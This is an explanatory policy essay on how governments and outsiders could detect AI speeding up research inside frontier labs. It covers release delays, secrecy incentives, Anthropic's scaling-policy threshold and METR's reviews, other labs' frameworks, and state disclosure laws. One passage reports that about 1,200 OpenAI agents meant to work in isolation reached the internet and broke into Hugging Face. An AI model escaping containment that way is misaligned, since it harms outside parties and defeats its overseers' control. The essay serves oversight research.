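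The faster AI progresses, the more progress a release delay of a given length hides. If a company releases a model three months after its staff start using it, the public is three months of progress behind at the normal pace, but twice as far behind if the pace doubles. In the middle case of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, the first year of a software-driven explosion produces roughly three years of progress at the normal pace. A three-month delay would then hide about nine months of normal progress, and a delay as long as GPT-4's would hide almost two years.

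The company might also wait longer than usual to release a model, since chips that serve customers can't do research at the same time. Ord adds that larger jumps between releases would remove society's chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. Independent testing can't make up for this loss if testers see only released models. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues, for example, covers public models.

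Algorithms are easier to hide than models. A better training method needs no building or supplier, and the company that develops it has a strong reason to keep it secret. Outsiders can study the weights of open models, but these may use different methods from the best closed models. They also trail the closed models by about four months, according to an estimate that Chan and colleagues cite.

Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold the measurements themselves, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence. It is plausible that publishing them would help rivals, but this concern is greatest for the evidence that outsiders most need. A government could use an estimate of how fast algorithms are improving, or of what limits research, to judge whether an explosion is near, and a rival could use the same estimate to decide where to invest.

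Companies may also want to exaggerate how much AI is speeding up their research, because investors like to hear it. But regulators may take a speedup as a reason to intervene, which gives companies an incentive to understate it. Unsupported statements from a company facing both incentives are therefore weak evidence in either direction.

Secrecy would not be perfect. Thousands of people work at the leading companies, and some would notice that their jobs had changed. Accidents can also expose internal systems. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation on cybersecurity tests got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident showed outsiders what OpenAI's internal agents could do, but gave them little evidence of how fast the company's research was going.

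### What Anthropic disclosed, and when

Anthropic has published more about this than most developers, so its record shows how well voluntary disclosure works at its best. Its rules are in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). The version in force took effect on 8 July 2026 and was the third new version in about ten weeks.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the policy gives two ways to meet its threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is progress at twice the normal pace. Several conditions apply to the second:

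- The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
- Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so extra staff or chips alone don't count.
- The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.
- Anthropic must either observe the doubling or expect it.

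The pace here is that of AI capabilities as a whole, so doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough.

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the evidence did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mostly because of other evidence, including its own tests. It recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, which change before the results show up in finished models.

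The August report discussed leading indicators, which Anthropic said publicly pointed to a speed-up of less than a factor of two. SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident than before that it was below the threshold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as normal.

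"Less than two" was accurate, but a reader could reasonably have taken it to mean 1.3. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

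METR published its review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it assessed. At twice the normal pace, those 16 weeks would bring more than seven months' worth of progress. Anthropic could therefore have crossed the threshold well before the public learned how close the call had been.

The next disclosures came from Anthropic's preparations to sell shares. Zinner compared three versions of the filing:

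1. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards.
2. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past. The amended filing also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
3. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and not on what it had observed from current ones.

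On 6 November, Cotra argued from METR's findings and the policy's wording that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic made its determination four days later. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

A day before the last filing, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Both statements can be true, because the filing concerns where the company's research is heading rather than a single model.

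It makes sense to base a warning on expectations, because by the time better scores show a faster trend, the research behind them is months old, and a company that waits for proof will act late. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they see what it is based on. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when, and it redacted its forecasts, among other material, from METR's assessment.

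Meeting the threshold affects what Anthropic discloses. The company plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to look for threats from both people and AI systems, and report its progress in risk reports that outsiders review. It also warned investors that, as AI speeds up its work, people may find parts of that work hard to understand and control. If the company itself can miss an acceleration, faster publication alone can't guarantee outsiders any warning.

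### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have promised

The companies use different thresholds, so the same speed-up could raise an alarm at one but not at another. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) set its critical level for AI self-improvement at either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A doubling like Anthropic's would fall far short of that fivefold speed-up. The framework also had a lower level, for AI that helps each researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would, but this was a measure of help to staff, not of the speed of progress.

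OpenAI promised to publish test results for major deployments. The public would learn about a model when it comes out, but the promise doesn't oblige the company to say whether unreleased models have sped up its research.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) included a level at which AI has made progress "substantially" faster than in the past, but it did not put a number on "substantially". The company said it would try to inform governments if a model that reached one of its levels posed a serious risk that safeguards did not address. Google could therefore decide that it had reached the level, judge its safeguards sufficient and tell nobody outside the company.

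Chan and colleagues list OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers that voluntarily track how far AI has automated their research, citing OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). OpenAI told METR that practically every part of the company uses AI, and Google told METR that AI contributes, to varying degrees, to almost all its coding, technical design and research ideas. These answers confirm that AI use is widespread, but they would be equally true whether AI had sped up research by 10% or tenfold.

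Anthropic gives more useful figures. It estimates that AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. Without similar figures from the other two, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is unusual or just more open.

### What state laws would reveal

Three American states have passed laws that apply to the largest AI developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) compares the laws' main requirements. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois audits.

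| State | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York (RAISE Act) | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | January 2027 | Similar to the other two, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

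None of these requirements would directly reveal that research had sped up, because faster progress isn't a safety incident and a company could double its pace without violating its own framework. Chan and colleagues conclude that current reporting rules, including those in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice, either cover internal AI research inadequately or don't specify what companies should measure.

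California's SB 53 comes closest, since it also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. But these summaries need not include the speed of research. For example, METR agreed with Anthropic's August report that the risk was low, but thought the speed of progress might already have doubled.

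Three months may also be too long. In Davidson and Houlden's model, software efficiency doubles about once in that time at the recent pace, but about eight times after AI has taken over the research. Illinois's auditors could learn more than they would from a written report if they look at internal research, but they will audit only once a year.

Outsiders have so far learned more through securities law than through any of these. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe the risks that matter to investors, which is how Anthropic's determination became public. But what gets disclosed depends on what lawyers consider important to investors, and the requirement doesn't cover companies that stay private.

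### Reporting without helping rivals

Chan and colleagues propose that companies report standard measures of automation and progress to governments and outside auditors. Companies would also have to explain how they decide to use a new model more widely internally, how people oversee it, and what has gone wrong. The strictest rules would apply to companies whose AI has research ability at the frontier or above a set level.

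If companies reported generation times, as Ord suggests, outsiders would have another early sign of acceleration. They could see that the time needed to design, train and start using a new model had fallen from six months to two, even before anyone had agreed on how to score the results. The reports would also reveal little about how a company had achieved the speedup.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three kinds of measure: how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The first and third would help most in detecting a software-driven explosion. A company could report how it divides its compute as a few percentages, without describing any experiments.

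The objection that publication helps rivals is much stronger for some information than for the rest. A description of a new algorithm could save a competitor months. Competitors would learn little from a generation time or a share of compute beyond how far ahead the company is. That could still do harm if they cut corners to catch up. The danger is greater between countries. Chan and colleagues warn that a state that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead might threaten or take pre-emptive action. They suggest agreeing in advance on how to share early warnings.

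Confidential reporting avoids most of these problems. Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders could test models before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies permanently, as American nuclear regulators do at power stations. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. METR's stay there showed that this can work, but also that the public may get a conclusion without most of the evidence. Using several organisations would help, since readers could at least see whether the evaluators agreed.

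A permanent inspector could also report much sooner than METR could after an eleven-week visit, but the report would still need to go to someone with the authority to act on it. Ord lists possible restrictions such as a monthly limit on capability gains or a compulsory pause at certain levels. A regulator could enforce these only with up-to-date figures from inside the company. Anthropic has said it will publish its own policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).
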